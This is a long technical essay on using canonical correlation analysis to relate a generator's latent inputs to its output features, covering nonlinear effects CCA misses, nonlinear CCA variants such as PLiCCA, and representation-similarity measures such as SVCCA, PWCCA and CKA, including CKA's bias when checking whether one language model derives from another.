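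A stable direction isn't necessarily useful. When Braun added instructions to the prompts, ten pairs were enough to produce almost the same vector every time for most datasets, but the vectors steered no better overall. Vectors for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 but similar average effects. So a canonical direction that reappears in every sample may be one of several that work, and not necessarily the best.

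The local vectors in *Curveball Steering* support analysing each class of output separately, as Harada and colleagues did with heartbeats. Within a class, an analyst could also group the latent vectors by region, run CCA on each group and compare the directions. If the directions differ a lot, a single direction for the whole class will work poorly for some starting points.

Hundia and colleagues' shortcut may also work with CCA. For a generator with several internal stages, one could compute the held-out canonical correlation at each stage and test steering only at the two or three stages where it is highest. None of these studies tried this, and Billa's results for early layers show why the steering test is still necessary.

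### Choosing a method

| Method | What the user must supply | Several features jointly? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input at a time | Starting vectors and an output score | No | Misses how inputs combine |
| Regression | Random inputs and one numerical measurement | No | Needs a separate fit for each feature |
| Classifier boundary | Random inputs and yes-or-no labels | No | Ignores differences of degree |
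| PCA inside the network | Access to activations and a person to name the results | Yes, but without measuring them | Components often mix features |
| Difference of means | Contrasting examples and access to activations | No | Unreliable for many behaviours |
| CCA | Random inputs and several numerical measurements | Yes | Finds only linear relations, and pairs can mix features |

None of the studies above compares its directions with those from CCA, so we can only choose between the methods by how they work. For a single known target, such as the height of a heartbeat's peak, regression is simpler and CCA adds nothing. For a yes-or-no target, such as whether a face wears glasses, a classifier boundary is a natural choice. PCA makes sense when nobody knows what to measure, as long as someone has time to look through the components.

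CCA is the better choice when several measurements overlap and the analyst wants to know how many separate linear controls the generator has. Suppose someone measures ten properties of a synthetic voice, including four versions of pitch. Ten regressions would give ten directions, and the analyst would still have to work out which were nearly the same. CCA can show that, say, three pairs account for most of the inputs' effect on all ten properties. With hundreds of inputs and measurements but few samples, a sparse version such as ECCAR may be necessary.

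The methods also work well together. An analyst can use CCA to find which features change together, then use regression to build a direction that changes the feature of interest while holding the others fixed. Both steps can use the same table of inputs and measurements, so the second adds almost no work. Changing single inputs from many starting points can then reveal effects like that of $z_3$, which both CCA and regression miss.

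## What linear correlation misses in a nonlinear network

In the toy generator, CCA gave $z_3$ a weight of zero, although $z_3$ contributes half the variance of $y_2$. When the inputs are normally distributed, we can work out exactly what CCA measures in a nonlinear network, and so which other effects it will miss.

### Covariance as an average slope

Take one standard normal input $z$ and a smooth output $f(z)$. The normal density $\varphi$ has the property that $\varphi'(z) = -z\varphi(z)$, so integration by parts gives

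$$\operatorname{Cov}(z, f(z)) = \int z f(z)\varphi(z)\,dz = -\int f(z)\varphi'(z)\,dz = \int f'(z)\varphi(z)\,dz = \mathbb{E}[f'(z)]$$

The covariance between the input and the output equals the average slope of the output over all inputs, a result known as Stein's lemma. With several independent inputs, the same is true for each one.

The Jacobian $J(z)$ is the table of slopes at one particular input, with a row for each measurement and a column for each latent number. For the toy generator, the Jacobian and its average are

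$$J(z) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & \sqrt{2}\,z_3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[J] = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The slope of $y_2$ in $z_3$ is positive for half of the inputs and negative for the other half, and the two halves cancel. The average is the same matrix $B$ that served for steering. Because $S_{xy}$ is the transpose of the average Jacobian and $S_{xx}$ is the identity, the matrix that CCA decomposes is

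$$M = \mathbb{E}[J]^\top S_{yy}^{-1/2}$$

CCA on normal inputs is therefore an SVD of the average Jacobian, after whitening the measurements.

*Review of ensemble gradients for robust optimisation* (Raanes, Stordal and Lorentzen, 2023) uses Stein's lemma for problems such as choosing the settings of oil wells. Each reservoir simulation takes a lot of computation, so engineers vary the settings at random and regress the simulated result on them. The usual justification for this regression treats the simulator as roughly linear near one point. Raanes and colleagues prefer Stein's lemma because it is exact and shows that the regression estimates the average slope, "not the gradient at a point".

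The heartbeat generator has uniform inputs between −1 and 1, for which the same calculation gives a weighted average:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(z, f(z)) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1 - z^2}{2}\, f'(z)\right]$$

Correlation gives the most weight to slopes near the middle of the input's range and none to slopes at the edges. *Weighted Poincaré inequalities, concentration inequalities and tail bounds* (2018) calls such a weight a Stein kernel. According to *First order covariance inequalities via Stein's method* (2019), the kernel is positive throughout the distribution's range, so an output that always rises with an input correlates positively with it, whatever the shape of the curve.

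The weighting can matter a lot. For $f(z) = \sin(3z)$ with uniform inputs, the plain average slope is 0.14 but the regression slope is 1.04, because the curve is steep in the middle and falls towards the edges. The weighting also affects the 2019 control test. In the simplified version with four equal loadings, the test ended with the first four inputs at 1, where the slopes had no influence on the CCA.

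The lemma needs a continuous output. An output that jumps can have zero slope almost everywhere and still correlate with an input, because each jump adds its height times the input density at that point to the covariance. For an output that jumps from −1 to 1 at $z = 0$, the covariance is 2 × 0.399, or about 0.80, the same as for the time of the maximum when two peaks compete.

### Effects that cancel

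The table applies the lemma to four outputs, all with standard normal inputs.

| Output | Slope in the input | Average slope | Correlation with the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sin(z)$ | $\cos(z)$ | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| $\sin(3z)$ | $3\cos(3z)$ | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| $z^2$ | $2z$ | 0 | 0 |
| $z_1 z_2$ | $z_2$ for $z_1$, $z_1$ for $z_2$ | 0 | 0 for both |

The input completely determines the first two outputs, which are both sine waves. But $\sin(z)$ rises throughout the range that contains 88% of the inputs, while $\sin(3z)$ turns down at 0.52 and up again at 1.57. If the inputs are instead uniform between −1 and 1, the second turn lies outside their range, and the correlation of $\sin(3z)$ with its input is 0.83. So a low correlation may be due as much to the spread of the inputs as to the network.

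We can steer $\sin(3z)$ despite its low correlation. Starting from $z = 0$, a step of 0.52 raises it from 0 to its maximum of 1. But averaged over many random starting points, no step of any size changes it by more than 0.011. CCA correctly indicates that the average effect is small, but this is of little use for changing one particular output.

The product $z_1 z_2$ is an interaction, meaning that the effect of each input depends on the value of the other, as in the earlier example of two coin flips. Neither input correlates with the output, and no weighted sum of them does either.

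Partial cancellation is harder to notice. If an input raises a peak by 1 for 60% of starting points and lowers it by 1 for the rest, its average effect is 0.2. CCA would show a weak positive effect, and the user would probably conclude that the input raises the peak slightly from every starting point.

CCA can still find the right direction when a measurement is a curved function of the inputs. Suppose the measurement depends on the inputs only through one weighted sum, so that $f(z) = g(a^\top z)$ for some curve $g$. Its gradient, the list of its slopes in all the inputs, is $g'(a^\top z)\,a$, which is a multiple of $a$ at every point. The average gradient is therefore also a multiple of $a$, so with normal inputs CCA on that measurement finds exactly the right direction unless the average of $g'$ is zero. *Functional linear and single-index models* (2022) tested a linear estimator on curves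 such as $3u + 10\sin(u)$. The estimator recovered the direction and worked equally well with uniform inputs, which the theory does not cover.

Weak average slopes require more data to detect. If a measurement is $\sin(3a^\top z)$ with 96 inputs and $a$ of length 1, the true correlation is 0.05, but a regression on 10,000 samples would give a correlation of about 0.10 by chance alone.

### Three ways to recover them

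The first option is to add squares and products of the inputs as extra columns. In the toy generator, a column for $z_3^2$ makes $y_2$ an exact weighted sum of the columns, and both canonical correlations become 1. Because they are tied, one has to regress $y_2$ by itself to get a definite answer.

The number of squares and products grows quickly with the number of inputs, reaching 4,656 for 96 inputs. Adding them as columns would raise the noise ceiling from 0.12 to roughly 0.71 with 10,000 traces and seven measurements, and from 0.04 to about 0.23 with 100,000 traces. Squares and products also capture only some kinds of curve. They add nothing for $\sin(3z)$, and even a column for $z^3$ would raise the correlation only to 0.18.

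Tian, Wu and Feng (2025), in *Nonlinear Multiple Response Regression and Learning of Latent Spaces*, get at the same information without fitting thousands of weights. Their first-order method is close to CCA. For standard normal inputs, it averages the products of inputs and outputs and applies an SVD. The theory behind it assumes that the average slopes don't vanish, which is the assumption that $z_3$ violates. Their second-order method uses curvature instead. For standard normal inputs and a single output $y$, it relies on the identity

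$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,(zz^\top - I)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla^2 f(z)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the table of second derivatives, averaged over all inputs. For $y_2$, the only nonzero entry is the second derivative with respect to $z_3$, which is √2.

The second-order method needs a larger sample than the first-order method. For $p$ inputs, it needs more than $p^2$ samples, or about 9,200 for 96 inputs and 262,000 for 512, whereas the first-order method needs a number proportional to $p$. In simulations with 30 inputs and up to 9,000 samples, the second-order method found the relevant directions of nonlinear outputs better than a linear method or a neural network, provided the sample was large enough. Tian and colleagues average the curvature over all the outputs. For a generator, it would be safer to treat each measurement separately, since upward curvature in one measurement could cancel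 downward curvature in another.

The analyst can also run the analysis near one chosen input, by adding small random numbers to a single latent vector and regressing the measurements on them. The slope of $y_2$ in $z_3$ is then 1.41 near $z_3 = 1$ and −1.41 near $z_3 = -1$. Each slope is correct near its own starting point and useful to someone who starts there.

The spread of the random numbers affects the estimated slope. For $\sin(3z)$ near zero, the true slope is 3. Random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1 give an estimate of 2.87, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives 0.97, and the full spread of 1 gives 0.03. Raanes and colleagues describe this as blurring and note that some of it can help, because following the exact slope of a bumpy function may lead only to the top of the nearest small bump. For steering, a spread about the size of the intended step seems sensible.

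A local analysis describes only one neighbourhood, so it has to be repeated for every starting point, with at least 97 outputs each time for 96 inputs. Someone who has the network's weights can usually compute the Jacobian directly. Regression suits local analysis better than CCA because every smooth generator is almost linear in a small enough neighbourhood. Without hidden randomness, the canonical correlations there all approach 1 and no longer rank the pairs.

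The remaining option is to average squared slopes, which cannot cancel. Engineers use this approach under the name of active subspaces. For each starting point, one multiplies the gradient of a measurement by its own transpose, averages the resulting tables, and finds the directions with the largest values. For $y_2$ the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top\big] = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

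Now $z_3$ ranks first. Its score is twice that of $z_1$, although each supplies half the variance, because squared slopes give more weight to rapid changes in the output. The difference is much larger for $\sin(3z)$, whose average squared slope is nine times that of a straight line with the same variance. Squaring also removes the slope's sign, so the method can show that $z_3$ matters but not which way to move it. The method also needs a gradient at every starting point. Without access to the network's weights, estimating the gradients for 96 inputs at 1,000 starting points would require 97,000 outputs.

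The table shows what each method returns for $y_2$.

| Method | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average slope (regression, CCA on $y_2$ alone) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average curvature | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Slope near $z_3 = 1$ | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Slope near $z_3 = -1$ | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Average squared slope | 1 | 0 | 2 |

I would start with the average squared slopes to find which inputs CCA has missed, then use local slopes to steer with them.

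### Kernel and deep CCA

Statisticians have also developed nonlinear versions of CCA. Karakasis and Saad motivate theirs with the example of speech. The positions of the tongue and lips determine the sound, but the relation is curved, and different vocal tract shapes can produce nearly the same sound. Weighted sums of the two sets of measurements may therefore recover little of what they share.

Kernel CCA replaces the weighted sum of inputs with a weighted sum of similarities. A kernel is a function $k$ that scores how alike two samples are, and the variate for a new input $x$ is

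$$u(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i)$$

Kernel CCA assigns weights to the $n$ samples, not to the inputs, so we can't look up the weight of an input such as time step 3. *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (2018), a tutorial on CCA, warns that tracing a kernel variate back to the original variables is harder and "in certain cases impossible".

With as many weights as samples, the method can also fit noise perfectly. Akaho added a penalty for this reason in *A kernel method for canonical correlation analysis*. Chen, Mo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Canonical Correlation Guided Deep Neural Network* that computing time is another problem. A table of similarities among 100,000 samples has ten billion entries.

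*Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Andrew, Arora and colleagues, 2013) uses neural networks instead. A separate network processes each set of variables, and training adjusts both networks so that their outputs correlate as strongly as possible. This avoids the fixed kernel, but each variate is now the output of a network with thousands of weights or more, so using deep CCA to explain a generator adds two networks that also need explaining. *Canonical Correlation Neural Networks* (2026) lists the loss of interpretability as a drawback of these methods.

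One can still compute loadings by correlating each input with a deep variate, but these are linear correlations, so they miss the same effects as before. Even if deep CCA learned $y_2$ perfectly as a function of the inputs, the loading of $z_3$ would be zero.

Nonlinear CCA has a more basic difficulty when the generator has no hidden randomness, because the latent vector then fully determines the measurements. *PEIRA* (2026), which states nonlinear CCA formally, excludes this case by assumption. Any function of the measurements, such as the cube of the maximum, is also a function of the latent vector, so the two form a pair with a correlation of 1. There are infinitely many such pairs, and their correlations give no reason to prefer one over another. To learn anything about the generator, an analyst has to restrict the functions allowed on at least one side.

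### PLiCCA, with one side linear

Buenfil and Lila (2026), in *A Correlation Analysis Approach to Finding Interpretable Latent Representations*, keep one side linear. Their method, partially linear invertible CCA (PLiCCA), is for data such as brain scans, where one set of variables is complex and the other is a list of readable facts about the same people. Write $Y$ for the scans and $X$ for the facts. PLiCCA looks for a nonlinear function $g$ of the scans and weights $\theta_i$ on the facts that solve

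$$\max_{g,\,\theta}\; \sum_{i} \operatorname{corr}\!\big(g_i(Y),\; \theta_i^\top X\big)^2$$

As in ordinary CCA, the variates on each side must be uncorrelated with one another. The weights on the facts are sparse, so only a few fact variables contribute to each pair.

The function $g$ must also be approximately invertible, meaning that a second function can rebuild each scan from its variates with little error. One can then interpret the nonlinear side by changing a single variate, rebuilding the scan and looking at what has changed. Deep CCA does not provide a way to rebuild the scan from its variates.

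Buenfil and Lila prove that the problem is equivalent to a regression in which $g(Y)$ should lie close to a weighted sum of the facts. Training could make both zero, which would be a perfect but useless match. The exact regression prevents this by requiring every direction in $g(Y)$ to have a minimum variance. This is awkward to enforce while training a network, so they approximate the regression with two familiar kinds of generative model.

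One version is a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE). An encoder compresses each scan to a few numbers, training adds noise to them, and a decoder rebuilds the scan. Leaving out the sparsity penalty, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert g(Y) - B^\top X \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert Y - f(g(Y) + \varepsilon) \rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the decoder, $\varepsilon$ is the noise and $\lambda$ balances the two goals. The noise keeps $g$ from collapsing. If the encoder shrank its numbers towards zero, the noise would drown them and the decoder could not rebuild the scan. Buenfil and Lila prove a lower limit on the total variance of the encoder's numbers, but not on each one, so they discard any that have gone flat. A final calculation like ordinary CCA then produces the ordered pairs.

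The other version uses a normalizing flow, a network whose steps can all be undone exactly. The flow maps an existing compressed representation $W$ of the scans to new coordinates that line up with the facts. To prevent collapse, training penalizes the flow for shrinking volumes, as measured by the determinant of its Jacobian.

Buenfil and Lila first tested both versions on small artificial pictures of rings. Each ring had a hole radius, a width, a contrast and an ellipticity. Of 30 accompanying variables, one correlated at 0.9 with the contrast, another correlated at 0.7 with the ellipticity, and the rest were noise. They trained each method on 300 rings. On new rings, the first two correlations added up to 0.96 for the VAE version and 0.90 for the flow version, against 0.68 for deep CCA. Changing one variate of the VAE version altered the contrast, and changing the other altered the ellipticity.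 This is a good result, but the true correlations add up to 1.6, so even the VAE version recovered only about 60% of the total.

Buenfil and Lila took the brain data from the Human Connectome Project, which also supplied the 1,003 people in their 2024 study. This time they trained on 700 people and validated on 303. They described each person's brain activity with 2,346 numbers measuring how strongly the signals from 68 regions varied together. The largest weights in the first pair belonged to measures such as processing speed, card sorting, drinking and sedative use. They connect this with a pattern of positive and negative traits found in an earlier study.

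They also compared methods on these connectivity data and on measurements of the thickness of the brain's outer layer. The table gives the sum of the first ten correlations in the validation group.

| Method | Can it rebuild the scan? | Cortical thickness | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLiCCA, VAE version | Yes | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| PLiCCA, flow version | Yes | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| Deep CCA with an autoencoder | Yes | 0.83 | 0.95 |
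| Deep CCA | No | 0.55 | 1.69 |
| Deep CCA, soft-decorrelation variant | No | 0.61 | 1.86 |

The correlations total 1.12 over ten pairs, or about 0.11 per pair, and with 303 people a single correlation has a standard error of about 0.06, so the relations are weak. For connectivity, two methods that cannot rebuild the scan found stronger correlations, so being able to interpret the variates meant accepting weaker ones. The paper calls the VAE version the best invertible method on both correlation and reconstruction error for both kinds of data, but in its table, deep CCA with an autoencoder had less than half the VAE version's reconstruction error on connectivity. The comparison also included 20 variables that Buenfil and Lila had removed as confounders in the main analysis, and some of the correlation may come from those.

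The doctoral thesis *Integrative Analysis of Non-Euclidean Data* (Buenfil, 2025) gives the strongest argument for training with the facts. An ordinary VAE trained on cortical thickness learned variables that showed no correlation with the facts about each person. PLiCCA's variables did correlate with them, using 50 of the 150 facts. But on an artificial dataset of rings and discs, an ordinary VAE followed by sparse CCA also found high correlations, because the VAE's variables happened to be nearly linear in the right features.

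None of this explains a generator that is already trained. The VAE version trains a new encoder and decoder, so its readable variates belong to the new network. The heartbeat generator's owner could use it to get a second generator with better controls, but would learn nothing more about the first.

The flow version comes closer because it can leave an existing decoder unchanged and put new coordinates in front of it. One could use a GAN's latent vector as $W$ and the output measurements as $X$. Buenfil and Lila don't try this, but many GANs have a normally distributed latent vector, as the theory for the flow version assumes for $W$. For the toy generator, the coordinates $y_1$, $y_2$ and $z_3$ would work, after rescaling and removing the correlation between the first two, because they determine all three latent numbers. But a straight move in such coordinates can be a curved path in the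 original latent space, and the flow that connects the two is itself a network.

Which side stays linear also matters. An analysis that allows any function of the measurements but only linear functions of the latent vector still misses $z_3$. The toy generator gives the same measurements for $z_3$ and $-z_3$, so no function of the measurements can correlate with $z_3$.

### Behaviour and internal mechanism

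CCA uses only pairs of inputs and outputs, so two networks that always give the same output for the same input will produce the same table, and therefore the same loadings, even if they compute the output in different ways.

Two networks can have the same CCA loadings but respond differently when a unit is switched off. Network A has one internal unit, which computes $z_1 + z_2$. Network B has two, which compute $z_1 + z_2 + z_3$ and $z_3$, and it outputs the first minus the second. Both networks output $z_1 + z_2$, and $z_3$ has a loading of zero in both. But if an engineer switches off the second unit in network B, the output becomes $z_1 + z_2 + z_3$, which depends on $z_3$.

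Networks that behave differently can have identical canonical pairs. For example, we can replace the toy generator's second measurement with $y_2 = z_1 + z_2 z_3$. Its variance is still 2, its covariance with $y_1$ is still 1, and $z_1$ is still the only input that correlates with it. CCA uses no other information about $y_2$, so every weight, loading and canonical correlation stays the same. However, the effect of changing $z_3$ on $y_2$ now depends on $z_2$ instead of the starting value of $z_3$.

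The analysis can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose a network's output is wrong by ten standard deviations on one input in a million. In standard units, this changes the covariance between each input variable and the output by less than 0.0001, and a sample of 100,000 inputs would most likely include no such case.

In the heartbeat study by Harada and colleagues, CCA linked the first four time steps with the height of the peak on ECG200. This is likely because an LSTM carries information forwards in time, but that explanation comes from knowing the architecture. The loadings would look the same if the network relied on its early inputs for some other reason.

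A user who only wants to steer can fairly say that none of this matters. They want a higher peak, and the method works for them if a step along some direction raises the peak from nearly every starting point. The network's internal computation could change completely without affecting them, as long as the outputs stayed the same. The analysis also needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on an LSTM, an image generator or a commercial model whose weights are secret.

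I think this reply is right for an unchanged network given the kind of inputs on which the user tested the steering. It no longer holds when someone retrains the network, edits its internal units or takes a step far beyond the sampled range.

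## How the method differs from SVCCA and other measures of representation similarity

CCA on inputs and outputs can't distinguish two networks that give the same outputs but compute them differently. To compare the insides of networks, researchers apply CCA to activations instead. The best-known version is singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *SVCCA*. It measures representation similarity, or how alike two sets of activations are on the same examples, but it does not show which inputs control which features of an output.

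### How SVCCA works

Comparing two networks neuron by neuron tells us little, because training from a different random start can put the same information into different neurons or spread it over many. Raghu and colleagues therefore describe a neuron by the list of its outputs on a fixed set of examples, and a layer by all the weighted sums of those lists. They compare two layers in four steps:

1. Run the same examples through both layers and record the activations. Each layer gives a table with one row per example and one column per neuron.
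2. Apply a singular value decomposition to each table and keep the directions that vary most, until they account for 99% of the variance.
3. Run CCA on the two reduced tables.
4. Average the canonical correlations.

The layers can belong to two networks, to one network, or to the same network at two moments in training. With $c$ canonical pairs, the score is

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\rho_i$$

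Step 2 is there because CCA ignores how much each direction varies. Raghu and colleagues give the example of a layer A with 50 directions and two layers, B and C, with 200 each. Both B and C contain A's 50 directions, and their other 150 are noise in B but useful in C. Plain CCA finds 50 perfect correlations whether A is compared with B or with C. If the noise is weak, step 2 removes it, which leaves 50 directions in B and 200 in C. But the average correlation is still 1 in both cases, because A limits the number of pairs to 50. To see the difference, a user has to check how many directions step 2 kept.

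Raghu and colleagues mostly used small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They trained the same network from two random starts, used SVCCA to find the directions the two shared, and then restricted a layer of 512 neurons to the top few directions. Without retraining, the network was nearly as accurate with 25 directions as with all 512 neurons. Matching that accuracy with individual neurons took far more than 25, whether they were chosen at random or for being the most active. Even 100 well-chosen neurons could not match the accuracy of 20 directions, so the useful directions were spread over many neurons.

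They also compared each layer during training with its final state and found that the layers nearest the input settled first. They therefore stopped updating the lower layers early, which saved computation and seemed to make the networks slightly better on new images.

One experiment by Raghu and colleagues comes close to input-output CCA. They measured how strongly each layer of a larger image classifier correlated with the scores it computes at the end for five classes. Four of the classes were dog breeds, in two pairs that look alike, and the fifth was fire engines. The two breeds in each pair had nearly the same correlations across the layers. The correlation with the fire engine score rose in earlier layers than the correlations with the breed scores, which suggests that fire engines are easier to recognise.

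With a single class score on one side, ordinary CCA amounts to regression. This also gives every neuron a weight, but Raghu and colleagues plotted only the strength of the correlation at each layer. The value at the last hidden layer is not informative, because a class score is normally a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so plain CCA between the two would give a correlation of 1 in any network. How early the correlation rises is more interesting. The experiment also used existing photographs, so a layer could correlate with the fire engine score because it responds to streets or to the colour red.

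### A score or a list of variables

| | SVCCA | CCA on a generator |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How alike are two layers? | Which inputs go with which output features? |
| First table | Activations of one layer | Latent vectors |
| Second table | Activations of another layer | Output measurements |
| Source of the rows | Usually existing data, such as photographs | Usually random draws |
| Main result | One score between 0 and 1 | Several pairs with their loadings |
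| Usual next step | Comparing scores across layers or networks | Steering |

SVCCA also computes weights, but they belong to neurons, which usually have no agreed meaning, so a large weight on neuron 214 explains little. In the heartbeat study, a large loading belonged to an early time step or to the maximum of the trace, which a reader could interpret immediately.

Averaging the canonical correlations would discard most of what a user of a generator wants to know. The toy generator's correlations are 1 and 0.577, which average 0.79. A generator with two correlations of 0.79 would get the same score, although its inputs would control no measurement exactly and linearly.

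### Why the first step doesn't help with random inputs

SVCCA's 99% variance cut is useful in a hidden layer because training makes some directions vary much more than others. Independent latent inputs with equal variance vary equally in every direction, which is also why PCA fails on raw noise. With 512 inputs, each direction accounts for about 0.2% of the variance, so the cut keeps about 507 directions and drops about five at random.

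A feature of the output is as likely to depend on a dropped direction as on any other. Dropping five of the 512 directions removes about 1% of what the inputs explain linearly, so the step does little harm but has no benefit either. Keeping only 50% of the variance would do real harm, because it would discard about half of the latent space and, on average, about half of the linear relation with each measurement.

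The step can be useful on the output side. If two near-duplicate measurements correlate at 0.99, their difference accounts for only 0.5% of their combined variance, so the step removes it. But the step would also remove a real feature that varies little, such as the depth of a shallow notch in a heartbeat. With seven measurements, it is easier to look for near-duplicates in the correlation table and decide about each one.

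### Projection-weighted CCA

In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) objected to the plain average in step 4. Networks often use only part of a layer, so the average includes many directions that don't matter, which can make two layers look less alike than they are.

To test this, Morcos and colleagues compared a layer during training with the same layer at the end. Many of the canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. They then followed the 100 directions that had stabilised best by the middle of training and the 100 that had stabilised least. The first group stayed stable for the rest of training, while the second kept drifting, which suggests that the second group was mostly noise.

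Their solution, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), gives more weight to the pairs that account for more of the layer's activations:

$$\text{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, z_j\rangle|$$

Here $h_i$ is the layer's $i$-th canonical variate, scaled to length 1, and $z_j$ is the list of outputs of neuron $j$. If the data are centred, each term in the sum for $\alpha_i$ is proportional to the absolute value of neuron $j$'s canonical loading times the standard deviation of its outputs. A pair therefore gets a high weight if many neurons have large loadings on it.

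In standard units, the toy generator's two measurements have loadings of 1 and 0.5 in the first pair and 0 and 0.866 in the second. The formula therefore gives weights of 1.5 and 0.866, and the weighted average is 0.85, compared with a plain average of 0.79.

PWCCA is closely related to the redundancy index. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that squaring the correlations and the terms of $\alpha_i$ turns PWCCA into the share of variance that a linear regression explains. For the toy generator, this share is 0.75, the total redundancy calculated earlier.

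Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to compare five networks trained on the correct labels of CIFAR-10 with five trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. The early layers were equally similar in both groups. In the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks were no more similar to one another than to the networks trained on correct labels.

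Wider networks were also more alike than narrow ones, and more accurate on new images. Across these networks, the correlation between accuracy and PWCCA distance (one minus the similarity) was −0.96. Morcos and colleagues suggested that similarity might predict accuracy without a separate test set. More recent work makes this doubtful as a general rule. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) varied the training data instead of the width and used a measure based on which examples are close together. They found that networks that do better on new data don't always have more similar activations.

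### More neurons than examples

Kornblith and colleagues had a more basic objection to CCA, which gives the same correlations if one replaces a layer's activations with any invertible set of weighted sums of them. They proved that any score with this property becomes useless when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. The property can seem desirable because the next layer can undo such a mixture by adjusting its weights.

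The argument is simple when the two numbers are equal. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the activation tables of two layers, both square and invertible. Then $A = X^{-1}Y$ is also invertible, and $XA = Y$. The score must stay the same when $XA$ replaces $X$, so $X$ and $Y$ have the same similarity to any third layer, whatever the two layers compute.

Image networks often meet this condition. A layer with 96 channels on a grid of 32 by 32 positions has 98,304 neurons, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. One could collect more examples, but Kornblith and colleagues considered it unnatural to need more data to compare networks than to train them.

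They also argued that the amount of variation along a direction is informative. The largest principal components were similar across networks trained from different random starts. CCA ignores how large each component is, so two networks that match only in their largest components can get the same score as two that match only in their smallest.

Their alternative, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the relations between examples:

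1. For each layer, compute the dot product between the activations for every pair of examples. With $n$ examples, this gives an $n \times n$ table of how similar the examples are in that layer.
2. Centre both tables.
3. Multiply the tables entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the overall sizes of the two tables.

If $X$ and $Y$ are the activation tables with their column means subtracted, the result is

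$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating a layer's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching a single direction changes it, so the proof above doesn't apply.

In CCA, the mean squared canonical correlation adds up the squared overlaps between every principal component of one layer and every principal component of the other, counting them all equally. CKA adds up the same squared overlaps but weights each by the variances of the two components. Kornblith and colleagues showed that ridge CCA, suitably scaled, lies between the two.

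One comparison of the measures used ten image networks with the same architecture, each trained from a different random start. It tested whether each layer of one network scored as most similar to the layer at the same depth in another, as it should.

| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA, average of squared correlations | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
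| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9% |
| Plain CCA, average correlation | 1.4% |

With about ten layers, guessing would match roughly 10% of them correctly. The result depends on the architecture. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, all the measures did clearly better than guessing, and plain CCA with squared correlations was among the best. The transformer layers all had the same width, unlike those of the image networks.

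CKA would be a poor replacement for CCA on a generator. Suppose seven measurements are exact weighted sums of 96 independent inputs with equal variance. All seven canonical correlations are 1, but CKA can't exceed √(7/96), or about 0.27, because 89 of the input directions have no effect on the measurements. The low score would accurately describe how alike the tables of inputs and measurements are, but it wouldn't show that the inputs completely determine the measurements.

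### High scores for unrelated data

CKA also has a serious bias, because it can give unrelated data a high similarity score. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA score of 0.976 for two unrelated tables of random numbers with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions.

The cause is the diagonal of the tables of dot products. If the numbers have a variance of 1, the dot product of a sample with itself is about 8,192, while the dot product of two different samples is typically about 90 in size. The two tables therefore look almost the same, with large, nearly equal numbers on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else.

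We can also derive the value directly. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proved that for unrelated data with $d$ uncorrelated dimensions of variance 1 in each table, the squared covariances between the tables add up to $d^2/(n-1)$ on average, not to zero. Doing the same calculation for the denominator, with normally distributed data, gives

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{n+d}$$

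For $n = 200$ and $d = 8{,}192$ this is 0.976, the value Tang and colleagues found. With 100,000 samples, it falls to 0.08.

The standard correction sets the diagonals to zero. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the two tables of dot products after this change, with row sums $k_i$ and $l_i$ and grand totals $k$ and $l$. The debiased numerator is

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij} - \frac{2\sum_i k_i l_i}{n-2} + \frac{k\,l}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right]$$

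The first term compares the tables entry by entry, and the other two replace the centring step. The denominator uses the same formula to compare each table with itself. This correction reduced the score for the random data from 0.976 to 0.001.

This matters because some researchers use CKA to check whether one language model derives from another. One such method, REEF, compares activations on only 200 texts and treats a score below 0.5 as a sign that two models are unrelated. Tang and colleagues tested seven language models, none of which derived from another. Even with the correction, every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, with an average of 0.69. When they replaced all the trained weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46, so training produced much of the similarity. Models trained on similar tasks and texts probably represent them in similar ways. A high debiased score can therefore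 reflect a real similarity even when neither model derives from the other.

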